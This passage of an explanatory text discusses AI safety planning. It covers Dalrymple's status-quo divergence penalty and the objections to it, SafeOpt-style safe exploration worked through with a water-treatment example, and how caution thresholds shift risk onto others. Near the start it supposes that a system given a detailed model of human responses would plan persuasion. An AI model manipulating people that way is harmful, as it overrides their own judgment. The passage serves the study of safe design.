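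A commenter on the proposal asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, and how the system could still achieve anything. Almost any useful action has side effects that spread through people's lives, and the system has to permit these while forbidding propaganda. The third row of the table supports this objection, because the two plans have the same worst case if people might react to the roadworks in any way at all. Limiting how many households react, as in the second row, avoids the problem, but that limit is a claim about human behavior and may be false.

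Dalrymple also acknowledged that someone could misuse the system by replacing the Knightian uncertainty about people with a detailed model of how they respond to language. The system's plans would then probably include persuasion. Making the model more accurate could therefore weaken this protection.

Another commenter suggested calculating the score as if the irrelevant variables kept their status quo values. This would remove a planner's incentive to control those variables but give it no incentive to leave them undisturbed. The designers would also need to know in advance which variables to protect.

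Penalizing divergence from the status quo is also a problem when the status quo is harmful. If a flood would have destroyed the town without the AI system, the penalty applies to preventing the flood. Dalrymple described the whole plan as a research agenda and put its chance of working in time at about 30%.

### Enlarging the confident region safely

If designers know a few safe actions and how quickly outcomes can change between similar actions, a system can explore from there. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt that does this. It assumes that the safety-relevant quantity *f* is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant *L*

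|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) gives a general version in which *L* is known and the operators start with at least one safe input. For the water plant, where turbidity must stay below a limit *h*, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Use past measurements to calculate a lower and an upper confidence limit for the turbidity and for the score at each dose.
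2. Add a dose x′ to the safe set if, for some dose x already in it, the upper limit on turbidity at x plus *L* times the distance from x to x′ is at most *h*.
3. Mark the safe doses that might still turn out to have the best score.
4. Mark the safe doses where a favorable measurement would add new doses to the safe set.
5. Try the marked dose with the greatest uncertainty.

Suppose *h* = 1.0 NTU and *L* = 0.05 NTU per milligram per liter, and the upper limit at a dose of 40 is 0.35 NTU. Turbidity can rise by another 0.65 before it reaches *h*, so doses up to 53 are safe. If the operators try 53 and the upper limit there becomes 0.55, the safe set extends to 62. If the upper limit at 62 becomes 0.80, the set extends to 66.

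*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes that the most uncertain settings are usually on the boundary of the safe set, which makes exploration efficient. So the operators learn most by testing settings at the edge of what the assumptions allow. If turbidity can really rise by 0.1 NTU per milligram per liter, the first trial at 53 may breach the limit.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendation and therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. They also define the best result reachable under the safety constraint and prove that SafeOpt converges to it. That result may still be worse than the best safe option. If turbidity exceeds the limit at a dose of 68 but falls back below it by 75, the plant's operators will never learn that 75 is safe.

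Choosing *L* is difficult. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), the value that follows from the standard assumptions is usually so large that it prevents expansion. With *L* = 0.5, the plant's first extension would reach only 41.3 instead of 53. SafeOpt also uses trials to expand toward settings already known to perform poorly. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) relies on the Gaussian process alone, without a separate *L*, so the choice of kernel determines how far each measurement extends the safe set.

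A moving machine must also be able to reach a new state and return from it. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) restricts exploration to states that allow both, and proves that exploration finishes in finite time. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to a machine whose dynamics are unknown. Its algorithm starts from a known safe set and runs only policies that are safe under every model still consistent with the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays safe and learns as much about its dynamics as it safely can, up to a chosen tolerance, within a bounded number of iterations.

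For environments with random outcomes, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses the upper confidence limit on danger to decide where the system may go and the lower limit to decide whether further exploration is worthwhile. A state may still be safe if its upper limit is above the threshold but its lower limit is below it. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) changes how a SafeOpt-style algorithm calculates its limits and proves a high-probability safety guarantee for each iteration, again from an initial set of safe settings. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a version of SafeOpt to tune a communications network, where exploration may involve settings with poorer coverage.

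These guarantees can have practical drawbacks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) points out that one earlier method needs someone to reset the system by hand at every time step. Another method, ActSafe, ignores reward when it first explores, so it may perform poorly while it learns.

The plant could try the same approach with the river by starting with a few kilograms of sludge and gradually discharging more. This would work only if someone counted the fish, any harm appeared before the next increase, and the harm grew smoothly with the amount. If fish die suddenly when the oxygen in the water falls below some level, the plant may see no harm in several trials and then cause a disaster with the next one.

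### How much caution, and at whose expense

Every method described so far has a setting that someone must choose. In SafeOpt, a parameter also called β sets how many standard deviations the confidence limits lie from the prediction, and *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) links this choice to risk assessment. If errors are normally distributed, the true value exceeds a limit three standard deviations above the prediction about 0.13% of the time. Over 100 independent trials, the chance of this happening at least once is about 13%, so a setting that looks strict for one trial may be too loose for a whole experiment.

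Designers who use the formula in Cohen and Hutter's theorem to choose β need to know *c*_E, which depends on the disaster to be avoided. They can't calculate how pessimistic to make the agent unless they can describe that disaster. Yu and colleagues chose their penalty weight λ by trial. That is reasonable in a simulation, but in a real plant, testing a λ that is too low may cause the accident the penalty was meant to prevent. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold as a main drawback of methods that constrain an agent's policies, because a poor choice makes the constraint too permissive or too restrictive.

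Designers can instead derive a threshold from the stakes. Plan C, which discharges sludge into the river, scores 3 points more than plan A but loses 50 if the fish die, so it is better on average only if the probability of fish deaths is below 3/50, or 6%. If the plant counts only a fine worth 5 points and ignores losses to people who fish downstream, the threshold rises to 60%. The operator would then keep the savings while other people bore most of the risk.

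Too much caution also harms people who don't choose the threshold. Patients may go without a useful drug, and the town's residents may pay to truck away harmless sludge. An operator who expects blame for accidents but not for missed benefits has a reason to set the threshold too low.

To resolve such conflicts, Dalrymple's plan would calculate how well each policy serves each stakeholder, then choose a policy through a formal bargaining procedure. Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be (they mention countries, companies and future generations), how much weight each would receive, and how anyone would measure their gains and losses. Future generations can't take part in the bargaining, so someone else would have to decide how much risk to accept for them.
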